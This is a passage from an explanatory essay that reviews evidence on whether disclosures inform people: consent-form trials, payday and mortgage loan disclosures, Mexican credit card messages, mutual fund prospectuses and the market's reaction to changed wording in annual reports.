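Comprehension was almost the same with the concise form as with the standard one. On randomisation, 82.0% answered correctly with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise one. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points better, with a confidence interval from 3.8 points worse to 5.2 points better. The median score was 13 out of 16 in both groups.

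Grady and colleagues conclude that shortening a form neither impairs nor improves comprehension. That is a fair summary of the results for the question on randomisation. For the total score, however, the confidence interval runs from 1.7 questions worse to 1.7 questions better, or about ten percentage points either way, so START doesn't rule out an effect as large as the gap between the medium and short forms in the 2026 trial. One sign of harm was that among Asian participants, those with the concise form scored 1.2 questions lower on average, but this may be chance, since the researchers checked several such subgroups.

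Two features of START probably reduced whatever effect the form had. The concise version was only slightly easier to read, with a reading level of 9.2 against 10.3, because sponsors and review committees resisted deeper changes. Staff also explained the study to everyone, usually for an hour or more at nearly half the clinics, which left less for any form to add.

The Japanese trial comes closest to a test of length alone. Matsui and colleagues mailed an 11-page form to 293 people and a five-page form to 288, all of whom had appointments for a health check where researchers would invite them to join a genetic study. The forms had the same layout, number of illustrations and measured vocabulary level, and the short one had about a third as many characters. But the short form also used plainer expressions and left out some details, such as the study's funding.

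Matsui and colleagues compared people who had read at least half of a long or short consent form and found no consistent difference in comprehension. Of 12 statements about the study, long-form readers did significantly better on one and short-form readers on another, as tends to happen by chance. About 72% to 73% of those who attended agreed to join, whichever form they had received. The main weakness is that the groups were small, with 76 readers of the long form and 92 of the short one. On a statement that half the people get right, the groups would have had to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

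Not many more people read the short form either. Among those who joined the study, 53% of those given the short form said they had read at least half of it before the appointment, compared with 47% for the long form. The difference was not significant. About a third of each group had read none of the form.

The longest form did not do best in any of these trials, and cutting about two-thirds of the text did no detectable harm overall in the two that involved real decisions. This is a good reason to prefer shorter forms, since patients are better off if they learn the same amount in a third of the time. But the trials give little support to the stronger claim, which people often make, that length itself prevents understanding. The one large gain came with a rewrite in plain language, and shortening the form produced no gain in the trial that held vocabulary constant. To settle the matter,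 researchers would have to test long and short forms, each in both plain and difficult language.

### Feeling informed

In the 2026 trial, more than 93% of each group felt well informed, including the group that read the long form. That group got a third of the questions wrong, and fewer than a third of its members could name the drug's most common risk. Asking only how well informed people felt would have shown no difference between the three forms.

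START showed the same pattern. Of the participants, 98.9% were very or somewhat satisfied with how they had learned about the trial, but one in five signed up without knowing that the timing of their treatment would be decided at random. Clinics also overestimated how much individuals understood. At 130 of the 154 clinics, staff said that their average participant understood the study very well before consenting. Participants at those clinics did score higher, but the clinic's opinion was a poor guide to what any one participant understood.

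*Closing the loop* found an even wider gap with a different kind of document, a summary of trial results. It surveyed people who had received the summary after taking part in PREPARE, a trial of two antiseptic solutions. Of the 145 who answered, 97.2% said the summary was easy to understand, but 37.9% picked the correct interpretation of the results. The second figure comes from only one question, which may have been tricky.

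People are less confident when asked more specific questions. In the Japanese study, over 90% were satisfied with the explanations as a whole, but only about 27% of those who had read at least half the form said they understood the possible disadvantages of taking part well. Matsui and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an issue and whether they recalled it correctly.

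One explanation is that people don't notice when they are missing a fact. A trial participant who believes that his doctor will pick the better drug for him thinks he knows what will happen, so he has no reason to ask whether treatments are assigned at random. This makes "Do you have any questions?" a weak safeguard. It also means that a signature, or a ticked box confirming understanding, shows little more than that the person feels he has understood.

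### What improves understanding

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 attempts to improve participants' understanding, all from randomised trials. The attempts used multimedia presentations, enhanced forms, extended discussions, quizzes with feedback, or miscellaneous other methods. According to Grady and colleagues, extended discussion and modified forms are the most promising methods in the reviews. Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which videos and other multimedia did not significantly improve understanding.

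The later trials of modified forms had different results. START found no benefit from a form that was much shorter but hardly easier to read, while the 2026 trial found a large benefit from a thorough rewrite. Both results make sense if improvements in understanding come mostly from clearer writing.

Unlike a document, a conversation lets the person explaining find out what the other has misunderstood. START offers some indirect support for the value of this. At clinics that had run more than ten other HIV studies, 84.7% of participants understood randomisation, compared with 72.5% at clinics that had run one to three. Results were also better at clinics that always mailed the form before the visit (86.0%) than at those that didn't always do so (77.9%), and most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for education and other factors. But nobody assigned clinics to mail forms or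 to gain experience, so both differences may reflect how well organised the clinics were.

Conversations are also harder to regulate. Emanuel and colleagues point out that an IRB can review only the written form and never hears what staff say. Committees therefore spend their effort on the form, even if other parts of the consent process teach people more.

In test and feedback, a staff member explains the study, asks the participant a few questions about it, corrects any wrong answers and asks again before the participant signs. This addresses the gap between feeling informed and being informed, because it doesn't rely on people to notice their own mistakes. In START, participants took the survey just after signing, and 796 of them did not answer the question about randomisation correctly. If staff had asked that question before participants signed, they could have explained randomisation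 again to only those people.

Test and feedback takes staff time, and people can learn to repeat the words "by chance" without understanding what they imply. If researchers teach and measure with the same questions, scores will almost inevitably rise, so a fair evaluation needs new questions, asked after some delay. In the study of health-plan payments that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, most people still scored below half after repetition and quizzing. That material was probably harder than a single fact about randomisation, and the method seems best suited to a short list of facts that matter to almost everyone.

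### The US rules on key information

American regulators have mostly tried to improve the consent form itself. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, now requires consent forms to begin with a concise summary. According to *New Informed Consent Expectations Should Aid Participants’ Understanding* (2024), published by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, guidance since 2019 has called for this summary to be written in language that a reader without medical expertise can follow. JD Supra's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Informed Consent* defines "key information" as whatever is most likely to help a person understand "why one might or might not want to participate in the research". This comes close to requiring forms to put the material facts first, although the drafter has to guess what would be material to people in general.

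The FDA oversees trials of drugs and devices, including those without federal funding, and has proposed a rule with the same requirement. In March 2024 the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule, issued draft guidance on how to write the summary. OHRP's web page for the guidance, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*, still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Industry has not resisted the general aim. The drug makers' association PhRMA called lengthy consent documents "generally unnecessary" in comments quoted in RAPS's *Stakeholders welcome FDA's informed consent key information*. Emanuel and colleagues report that Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already put elements of the medium form into their global templates.

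The 2026 trial tested the short summary on its own, whereas the rules place it in front of a full form. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given a summary routinely ignored the long form, so this difference may be small in practice. If patients in clinics do the same, the summary is in effect the consent form. Its readers would understand about as much as careful readers of the 21-page version, in much less time, but would miss what readers of the 14-page version learned.

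## Whether loan disclosures change what borrowers choose

The 2026 trial of consent forms could measure only what people said they would do in an imagined situation. Lenders record every loan, payment and closed account, so credit researchers can check whether a disclosure changed what people did with their own money.

### What a borrower has to work out

To compare two loans, a borrower needs to know the fees, the APR (a yearly rate that includes certain fees) and the total cost. The total also depends on how long the borrower will keep the loan, which the lender usually can't predict.

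Payday loans are a simple example. The lender hands over cash and collects the amount plus a fee from the borrower's bank account on the next payday. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, use a loan of $300 for two weeks with a fee of $45. Its APR is

(45 ÷ 300) × (365 ÷ 14) ≈ 391%.

A payday lender's price list accurately gives the fee as $15 per $100 borrowed, but this looks like an interest rate of 15%, which would make the loan cheaper than a typical credit card. The fee for borrowing $300 for two weeks is $45, but many borrowers can't repay on time and pay another $45 to extend the loan. A borrower who keeps extending it for three months pays $270 in fees and still owes the original $300.

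The APR can mislead too. Suppose another lender offers $300 at 36%, repaid in equal instalments over two years. The interest is about $125, nearly three times the cost of a payday loan repaid on time, even though the APR is much lower. The borrower also has the money for much longer. Whether the APR or the dollar cost is more useful depends on when the borrower will repay, which people often misjudge.

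### A disclosure that led people to dearer loans

If a borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's basic rate, the loan is worth more to the lender, which pays the mortgage broker who arranged it a "yield spread premium". The broker can use this money to reduce the borrower's settlement costs or keep it. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring brokers to disclose the premium, because it was concerned that they were keeping the money without borrowers' knowledge. Lenders that dealt with borrowers directly would not have had to disclose anything similar, even if they earned as much from the same loan.

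In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested the idea before it became law. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two pairs of hypothetical loans. Each pair had one loan from a broker and one from a direct lender, but the loans were not labelled as broker or lender loans. In one pair the broker's loan was cheaper, and in the other both loans cost the same. The participants were randomly divided into five groups of 103 or 104. Three groups saw a version of the premium disclosure on the broker's loan, and two control groups saw the same kind of cost form without it.

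| | No disclosure (two groups) | HUD's original version | Revised version | Revised version with FTC wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85% and 94% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Recognised that equal loans cost the same | 95% and 99% | 49% | 53% | 57% |

Between 16% and 27% of the people who saw the disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with 0% and 3% in the control groups. When the loans cost the same, most people who saw the disclosure and expressed a preference chose the direct lender's loan. They probably counted the premium as an extra cost or took it as a sign of a bad deal, although the form already gave the total.

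This is stronger evidence against a disclosure than a low reading rate, because participants read a true statement and made worse choices than people who hadn't seen it. Better drafting didn't solve the problem. The FTC staff wrote their own wording based on the revised version, and 27% of the participants who saw it chose the more expensive loan, significantly more than the 16% who did so after seeing the revised version.

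The experiment has two important limits. First, Lacko and Pappalardo used simplified forms that made the disclosure hard to miss, so the results apply to borrowers who notice and read it. Fewer people would do so in a full set of mortgage papers, and fewer would be misled. Lacko and Pappalardo calculated that errors on this scale could cost borrowers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but said this was not an estimate of the real cost. Second, all three versions showed the premium for only one of the two loans. The experiment therefore shows the harm of a one-sided rule, but not how borrowers would have chosen if direct lenders had also disclosed their earnings.

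### Redesigned mortgage forms

Lacko and Pappalardo supported other parts of HUD's proposal, including clearer statements of what a loan costs. Three years later, in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they tested what clearer forms could achieve. They interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers in depth and tested more than 800 others, some with the forms then in use and some with a redesigned prototype.

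When shown the existing forms, more than 80% of participants could not identify the total upfront costs, according to the Center for American Progress. Felix Salmon's *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (2007) quotes a summary in which two-thirds did not know that they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years. The participants had taken out a mortgage before, so first-time buyers might have done worse.

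The prototype grouped costs by function and pointed out the terms most likely to catch borrowers out. With it, 80% of people answered at least 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% of those using the existing forms, a much larger gain than in any of the consent-form trials. But the Los Angeles Times' *Confusion rife for borrowers, study finds* reports that the prototype did not reduce confusion about balloon payments (a large sum due at the end of a loan) or about why the APR differs from the interest rate. The prototype also covered only fixed-rate loans, which are easier to explain than loans whose rate can change.

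In November 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that redesigned mortgage disclosures, merging the overlapping forms required by two older laws into a Loan Estimate, which borrowers receive early on, and a Closing Disclosure. According to the CFPB's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)*, the rule took effect in October 2015 and the bureau had to assess it within five years.

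According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Assessment of TRID Mortgage Loan Disclosure Rule*, the October 2020 assessment found that the new forms made it easier for borrowers to find key information, compare the first disclosure with the final one, and compare offers from different lenders. The bureau was less certain that borrowers understood more. It called the evidence mixed but said that it "leans positive" (quoted in Reg Report, 2020).

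Evidence that the rule affected the market was weaker still. Goodwin's *CFPB Releases Assessment of TRID Mortgage Loan Disclosure Rule* (2020) summarises the finding that interest rates and other market outcomes changed only briefly, if at all. This gives little support to the expectation that clearer forms would make lenders compete harder on price. But the rule applied to the whole country at once, so the bureau had no untreated group of lenders for comparison, and a small lasting effect on interest rates would be hard to detect.

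In comments on the planned assessment, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, asked whether the new forms encouraged people to shop for credit better than the old ones. It also asked whether the APR should move to the first page, which gives the contract interest rate instead.

### Adding up the cost on a payday envelope

Bertrand and Morse ran a field experiment in 77 shops of a national payday lender, across 11 states, in 2008. The clerks normally put a borrower's cash in a company envelope. On randomly chosen days they used one of three special envelopes instead:

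- **APR:** a comparison of the typical rate on a payday loan (443%) with rates on a credit card (16%), a car loan (18%) and a subprime mortgage (10%).
- **Dollars:** the fees for owing $300 for two weeks, one month, two months and three months, next to the cost of owing the same amount on a credit card. Over three months, the payday loan cost $270 and the card $15.
- **Refinancing:** a simple picture of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before they pay it off.

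Borrowers had already signed for their loan when they received the envelope, so it could influence only later borrowing. The lender supplied records of later loans for the 1,441 people who agreed to take part, about a fifth of the customers the clerks asked.

Over the next four months or so, people who received the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar envelope reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The standard error of this estimate was 2.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The effect was larger in the second pay period than in the first, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to pay off their loans.

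A telephone survey of 185 participants suggests why this figure helped. When asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months, about 40% said they didn't know, and most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period. The envelope showed the fee added up over multiple pay periods, a total that few participants had worked out themselves.

Later writers have made the contrast between dollars and APRs look sharper than it was. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, cite the published payday study as finding that APR comparisons had no effect. In the 2010 version of the paper, the APR envelope reduced the chance of borrowing by 3.5 percentage points. That effect was not significantly different from zero in the main analysis, but it was also not significantly different from the effect of the dollar envelope. People who received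 the APR envelope borrowed $38 less per pay period, while those who received the dollar envelope borrowed $55 less. The dollar figures have the best support of the three disclosures, but the experiment was too small to show that APRs don't work.

Borrowers may also have gone to another lender, whose records the researchers did not have. Bertrand and Morse repeated the analysis for shops with few or no competitors in the same postcode area and found that the dollar envelope's effect was at least as large, although these groups contained only 66 and 245 people.

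A greater worry is how lenders would respond to a permanent rule. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that the experiment held lender behaviour constant, and argues that this seriously limits how far the result generalises. The lender in the experiment had agreed to cooperate. A lender that lost business because it had to print these figures might change its fees, or have its clerks reassure customers about the figures on the envelope.

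It is also unclear how large a reduction would count as success. An 11% reduction is small if payday borrowing is usually a mistake, but if most borrowers have an emergency and no cheaper source of money, the remaining 89% of the borrowing may be sensible. Bertrand and Morse leave this question open, but note that printing an envelope costs very little compared with financial education and doesn't risk the harm a ban could do to people who need the money.

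### Credit card messages in Mexico

Seira and colleagues ran a much bigger experiment with a large Mexican bank, using 167,190 credit cards held by clients in the bank's riskiest third. In February 2011, the bank sent messages to the holders of 77,175 of these cards, and the other 90,015 served as the control group. Each message showed the important number in very large type and arrived alone in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement.

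These clients' cards charged an average of 44% a year, but in a survey only 3% claimed to know their exact rate. On average, they thought that paying the minimum would clear their debt in 13 months, when it would actually take 27. Seira and colleagues estimated that an average client could save about 1,800 pesos a year, roughly a fifth of a month's income, by having the debt at the cheapest of Mexico's five largest banks.

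The table shows the effects in March, a month after the messages went out. Average debt was 17,391 pesos, and 18.3% of clients were late with their payments. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Message | Change in debt | Change in share paying late |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own interest rate | −35 pesos (unclear) | none |
| Months needed to clear the debt | +43 pesos (unclear) | none |
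| Debt above that of similar clients | −104 pesos (unclear) | −0.2 points (unclear) |
| The same, with advice | −29 pesos (unclear) | +0.2 points (unclear) |
| Warning that people overestimate their ability to pay down debt | −126 pesos | −0.2 points (unclear) |
| High risk of default compared with similar clients | −233 pesos | −1.5 points |
| Low risk of default compared with similar clients | +4 pesos (unclear) | +1.4 points |

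The interest rate is the central disclosure of the Truth in Lending Act and similar laws, but disclosing it had almost no effect on debt in this experiment. The experiment was large enough to rule out even a 1% reduction in average debt, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 160 pesos to a rise of about 90. Clients were also no more likely to close their accounts or open cards elsewhere.

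The months-to-pay message was personal, easy to understand and new to most recipients, yet it did not reduce debt. Among clients who already had high debts or often paid interest, it seems to have increased late payment slightly in April. Seira and colleagues suggest that some people gave up when they learned how long repayment would take. The low-risk message, which the bank added on its own initiative, congratulated clients on their behaviour, and more of them then paid late.

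Even the messages that worked had small effects, which disappeared within two months. Some of these effects may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many messages on several outcomes. After their strictest correction for this, only one effect remained statistically significant, and only at the 10% level: the less conventional messages, taken together, reduced March debt.

Seira reports another experiment, run with Negrín at two other banks, that tested whether borrowers may have needed a different fact, since knowing their own rate doesn't tell them whether another bank is cheaper. Some clients received a table of competing banks' rates and fees once, others received it every month for seven months, and a control group received nothing. Each group had about 30,000 clients, who were representative of all the bank's cardholders rather than only the risky ones. Neither the single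 table nor the monthly tables had a significant effect on debt or late payment.

An older result is more favourable to disclosure. In 1981 the US government weakened enforcement of the Truth in Lending Act for finance companies relative to banks. According to Seira and colleagues' summary of work by Stango and Zinman, borrowers who tended to underestimate APRs then became more likely to pay more at finance companies than at banks. The law had not changed average rates, but it seems to have protected the borrowers who were easiest to mislead. It may have done so by restraining what lenders told customers, which an experiment with letters can't measure.

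### Why the dollar figures may have worked

A common explanation is that people respond to a single figure about the decision in front of them and ignore general information about a product. The payday experiment fits this explanation well. Its borrowers had to decide every two weeks whether to borrow again, and they could easily compare $270 in fees with what else their family could do with the money. To use an interest rate of 44%, they would have to do several calculations to work out what it meant for that month's decision.

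The Mexican results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The number of months to clear a debt is also a single figure calculated for the individual client, yet disclosing it didn't work. One likely reason is that these clients owed about two months' income and would have had to cut their spending to pay faster, whereas a payday borrower who has repaid a loan can decline to take out the next one. Mexican clients who also had a card at another bank reduced their debt by 525 pesos, about 3%, after learning their interest rate, which suggests that information is more useful to people who have an alternative. However, this was one of several subgroups, and the reduction was no longer significant a month later.

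The two experiments also differed in country, product and the size of the effect they could detect. A proper test would show each borrower in a single group either a dollar total or a rate, at a time when some of them could easily switch or stop borrowing and others could not. Until then, it is reasonable to expect a well-chosen figure to change a minority of decisions where people have a real alternative, and a rate or a general description of the product to have very little effect.

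### Disclosure compared with limits on fees

The US Credit CARD Act of 2009 included both a new disclosure and direct limits on fees, so researchers can compare the two in the same market. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million card accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which are very similar. The researchers subtracted the change in costs on small-business cards from the change on consumer cards, which removes the effect of anything common to both, such as the recession. This method assumes that the two kinds of card would have followed the same trend without the act, as they had before.

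The disclosure, printed on monthly statements, gave the time and total cost of repaying the balance with minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. That last figure is close to ideal by the reasoning above, since it is the exact amount to pay this month. After the change, the share of account holders who paid at that rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these people would otherwise have paid less or more, and they found no change in payments overall. They estimate that the disclosure saved borrowers at most about $57 million a year in interest.

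The limits on fees saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, roughly 200 times the highest estimate for the disclosure. People with low credit scores saved the most, about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of higher interest rates or less lending, although banks had warned that they would make up the lost fees elsewhere. The researchers could confidently rule out only that banks recovered more than 61% of those fees through interest. Even at 61%, borrowers would have kept about $4.6 billion, some 80 times the highest estimate for the disclosure.

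The comparison is between two particular rules and is not entirely even. Many customers who banked online would have seen the disclosure only if they opened their full statement. The data also end two years after the main rules took effect, so they can't show whether banks later found other ways to recover the money. And a limit on fees cannot help people decide how much to borrow or how quickly to repay, as the disclosure was meant to do.

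Much of the saving also came from a rule that left the choice to the customer. Banks could still charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit, but only if the cardholder had explicitly agreed in advance. For people with low credit scores, over-limit fees accounted for more than half of the total fall in fees. After the act, cardholders who ignored the bank's paperwork could no longer be charged this fee.

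## Whether investors and professionals use prospectuses and annual reports

Borrowers usually have to make sense of a loan disclosure by themselves, but investment disclosures also go to analysts and fund managers, who study companies for a living and whose trades affect the price other investors pay. Studies of these documents can therefore show whether professionals use disclosures better than the public does, and whether their reading protects investors who read nothing.

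### A four-page prospectus

A mutual fund pools savers' money to buy shares or bonds. Its prospectus sets out the fund's aims, risks and fees, and sometimes runs to hundreds of pages. In December 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, proposed letting funds send buyers a "Summary Prospectus" of two to four pages instead, with the full version available on request. The SEC expected this to improve investors' decisions and make markets more competitive.

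*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the proposal before the SEC adopted it. The researchers asked 186 non-academic staff at Harvard to divide an imaginary $100,000 among four real share funds, and another $100,000 among four real bond funds. Each person later received 0.1% of the final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. A third had only the full prospectuses, a third had only the summaries, and a third had the summaries and could ask for the full versions. Very few asked, so the researchers combined the last two groups.

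The summaries did not change what people chose. For a one-year investment, total fees on the share portfolio averaged 3.86% for people with the full prospectuses and 4.18% for people with summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with summaries were no more confident in their choices, but they took 22.5 minutes on average instead of 31.2. The benefit was much like that of the concise consent form in START, where people also reached the same result with less reading.

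The experiment also included a check on whether people had understood the sales charges, known as loads. Suppose one fund charges a 2% load and another charges none. An investor who stays for a year breaks even on the first fund if it returns about 2% more than the second. An investor who stays for a month has to earn back the 2% in that month, which over a year would mean outperforming by

(1 ÷ 0.98)¹² − 1 ≈ 27%.

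Someone investing for one month should choose the fund with the lowest load, because nobody can sensibly expect a fund to outperform by enough in a month to cover a higher one. In one experiment, half the participants had a one-month investment, and they chose funds with loads averaging 3.00%, two percentage points above the lowest available. The Summary Prospectus listed the fees near the top but did not reduce this mistake.

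However, the mistake cost each participant only about $2, because 2% of the $100,000 portfolio is $2,000 and participants were paid 0.1% of the portfolio. Some may have understood the loads and decided that avoiding them wasn't worth the trouble. An earlier experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, which Beshears and colleagues discuss, found that a much briefer summary did make people more sensitive to a fund's past performance. But it used fictional funds and asked people only to rate their intentions, with no money at stake.

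### Choosing between near-identical funds

Three of the same researchers had already run an experiment with more money at stake. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) asked 730 people to divide $10,000 among four index funds that all track the S&P 500, a list of large US companies. The funds hold almost the same shares, so their returns before fees are nearly identical. The researchers made the investments themselves, so participants could not get advice or customer service from a fund in return for a higher fee. Participants should therefore have put everything in the cheapest fund, and the prospectuses contained all the fees.

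The participants were 391 Harvard staff, 252 graduate business students at Wharton and 87 students recruited mainly at Harvard. Each staff member received any gain that the $10,000 portfolio made in a month, and choosing the cheapest fund instead of the most expensive raised the expected payment by $94. Some participants received only the prospectuses, while others also received a page of extra information. The table shows the average fee on the $10,000.

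| | Harvard staff | Business students | College students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fund | $255 | $309 | $309 |
| Choosing at random | $431 | $443 | $443 |
| Prospectuses only | $456 | $421 | $431 |
| Prospectuses and a page on fees | $432 | $366 | $410 |
| Prospectuses and a page on past returns | $450 | $440 | $486 |
| Dearest fund | $581 | $589 | $589 |

Staff who were given the prospectuses read them for about 13 minutes on average, and paid slightly more in fees than they would have by choosing at random. Many people in all three groups seem to have chosen funds based on past returns. Each prospectus gave a return over a different period, so a fund that had started when share prices were low could show a higher figure without being any better. Choi and colleagues deliberately picked funds whose higher long-run returns went with higher fees. An ordinary set of funds might mislead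 people less, though fund advertisements often stress past returns too.

The page on fees gave each fund's cost in dollars, a format that had worked fairly well on payday loan envelopes. Business students who saw the page paid about half as much in avoidable fees, but staff who saw it paid only 12% less. Even with this page, 81% of business students and 90% of the other participants failed to choose the cheapest portfolio. Difficulty finding the fees therefore explains only part of why participants overpaid.

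Another page, which only staff received, explained that all S&P 500 funds aim to match the same index. It lowered their average fee by $15, but the effect was not statistically significant. No group received both this page and the one on fees, although people need both to choose well, because the funds are the same and only the fee matters. Someone who knows the fees but thinks the funds differ may reasonably pay more for one that looks better.

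Unlike the readers of consent forms, who felt well informed whatever they had missed, these investors had some sense that they needed help. Those who chose expensive funds were less confident in their choices and thought it more likely that a professional adviser would change their minds. Neither the longer nor the shorter prospectus gave them the help they needed.

### What professionals miss in annual reports

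Every company listed on a US stock exchange has to file an annual report, known as a 10-K, with the SEC. Investment firms pay professionals to follow these companies, and a missed fact can cost the firms a lot of money. If even these professionals overlook material facts, a lack of education or incentive can't fully explain the failures described so far.

Investors and professionals have more to read in annual reports than they used to. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) reports that the average 10-K, excluding tables, contained about six times as many words in 2014 as in 1995. The number of year-to-year changes to the text rose more than twelvefold over the same period.

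Few investors seem to look up the original document. Cohen and colleagues cite Loughran and McDonald, who found that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times immediately after it was filed. That count misses the many professionals who get filings through commercial services such as Bloomberg. Share prices are better evidence because they react to what investors learn from any source.

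Cohen and colleagues therefore asked whether changes in the text of a company's report predicted its later share price. If investors had read and understood the changes when the report came out, the price would have moved then, and the changes should not have predicted returns over the following months.

The researchers scored how similar each report was to an earlier one. According to CXO Advisory's *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?* (2018), they used four measures of similarity and each month sorted companies into fifths on each measure. A simple similarity score divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. For example, the medical company Baxter wrote in its 2008 report that "additional charges" related to its Colleague pump might be required in future. In the 2009 report, this became "substantial additional charges,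 including significant asset impairments". The old sentence had 15 distinct words, and the new one had the same 15 plus five more, so the score is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

The researchers then calculated the returns on a portfolio that bought companies whose reports had hardly changed and bet against those whose reports had changed most. Over the following year it earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or roughly 4% to 7% a year, more than standard risk models predict. The gains continued for up to 18 months and did not reverse, as they would have if investors had overreacted to the changes. On average, prices did not react when the reports came out.

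The abstract of *Lazy Prices* leads with a much larger return of 1.88% a month, but that figure applies only to changes in the section on risk factors. It is also far less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 3.2%, based on the reported t-statistic of 2.76. Because the researchers looked at several sections and topics, the largest result is more likely to be partly luck. The 4% to 7% estimate is a better guide to what investors missed.

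By the researchers' automated count, 86% of the changes had a negative tone. The 14% with a positive tone predicted higher returns. Changes in the text also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits. Companies with changed reports went on to earn less than the analysts covering them had forecast, apparently because the analysts had not allowed for what the new wording implied. This is perhaps the most direct evidence on professional readers.

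Baxter is one example. Its annual report for 2009, filed in February 2010, mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71% more often than the previous year's report. It mentioned the Colleague, an infusion pump that delivers food and drugs to patients, 182% more often. The share price did not react. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on infusion pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles. The clues look more obvious in hindsight than they were, since an investor in February could not have known which of the many changed passages would matter.

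Because of that difficulty, the main result may have another explanation. Cohen and colleagues attribute it to inattention, but prices would have been the same if investors had noticed a change and underestimated its importance. The failure could have come at the opening, understanding or weighing step. Risk is a less likely explanation because the researchers adjusted for the usual measures of it. Trading costs are also an unlikely explanation because the companies with changed reports were fairly large, worth $3.5 billion on average, and relatively cheap to bet against.

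The layout of the reports may have contributed. Nearly every table in a 10-K shows earlier years' figures next to the current ones, but the text appears without last year's version. Companies could file a copy with the changes marked at almost no cost, so that readers could go straight to them. Investors can also compare the two years' texts themselves with ordinary software. The data end in 2014, and more investors may have started doing this since then because text analysis became cheaper and *Lazy Prices* was published.

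### How a few readers can inform a market

Markets react to some of what companies publish. When a company announces its earnings, its share price typically makes a large move at once, followed by a smaller drift in the same direction. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Feldman and others that found a modest immediate reaction to changes of tone in managers' discussion of the company's results. Other research found that prices once reacted immediately to large changes in annual reports, but this reaction faded over time. The evidence that investors neglect disclosures is therefore strongest for changes of wording, and even those eventually affected prices.

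A share market also needs far fewer readers than it has investors. Offering good terms was profitable for a software seller only if enough buyers read the licence, but in a share market the amount of money readers can trade matters more than how many of them there are. An investor who learns that a company is worth less than its price can keep selling shares until the price has fallen. Everyone who buys later pays the lower price, including people who have never opened an annual report.

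The cost of reading is also small for an investor with a lot of money. Suppose, to invent some figures, that studying a company's filings costs $10,000, and that there is one chance in a hundred of finding a fact that changes the value of its shares by 5%. A fund that holds $100 million of the shares can expect to gain

0.01 × $5 million = $50,000,

which easily justifies the work. Someone who holds $10,000 of the shares can expect to gain $5. It is sensible for the fund to read and for the private investor to rely on the price.

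Prices can't perfectly reflect everything in the filings, because then nobody could earn a return by reading them, and people would stop. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz described a market in which investors earn a return for collecting information and bringing it into prices, so some delay is necessary for anyone to keep reading. But a gap of 4% to 7% a year in the shares of large companies, open to anyone willing to compare two documents, seems larger than that return would have to be.

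Professionals' imperfect reading of annual reports does surprisingly little harm to a private investor who holds the whole market. This investor owns both the companies whose reports changed and those whose reports did not, so overpaying for some is roughly offset by underpaying for others. An investor who picks a few companies can lose more. Even imperfect reading by professionals therefore protects a cautious saver much better than a prospectus does.

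### Where no price carries the judgement

The index funds in the experiment by Choi and colleagues show how limited this protection is, even within finance. A mutual fund sells its shares at the value of its holdings, plus any sales charge, or load. An expert who thinks the fees are too high can buy a different fund, but that doesn't lower the fees for the next customer. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that fees vary at least as much among S&P 500 funds as among funds with professional stock-pickers. They calculate that in 2007 private investors in S&P 500 funds paid $206 million more in annual expenses than they would have in the cheapest fund without a load. Some of that money may have bought advice or other services.

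Outside finance, there is usually no market price through which experts' knowledge can benefit other people. A doctor who reads a trial's consent form carefully may tell her relatives not to join, but the next patient still receives the same form and the same offer. If several experts each find a different problem, nothing automatically combines their findings. Patients benefit only if they hear from one of these experts or someone with authority changes the trial.

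A share price also omits the reasons behind it, which some decision-makers need. When Baxter's shares fell, investors learned that the company was worth less, which was what they needed to know. But a hospital needed to know which pumps had battery failures and software errors, and an official who has to approve or stop a product needs the same kind of detail. Harm to outsiders may not even lower the share price if the company doesn't expect to pay for it.

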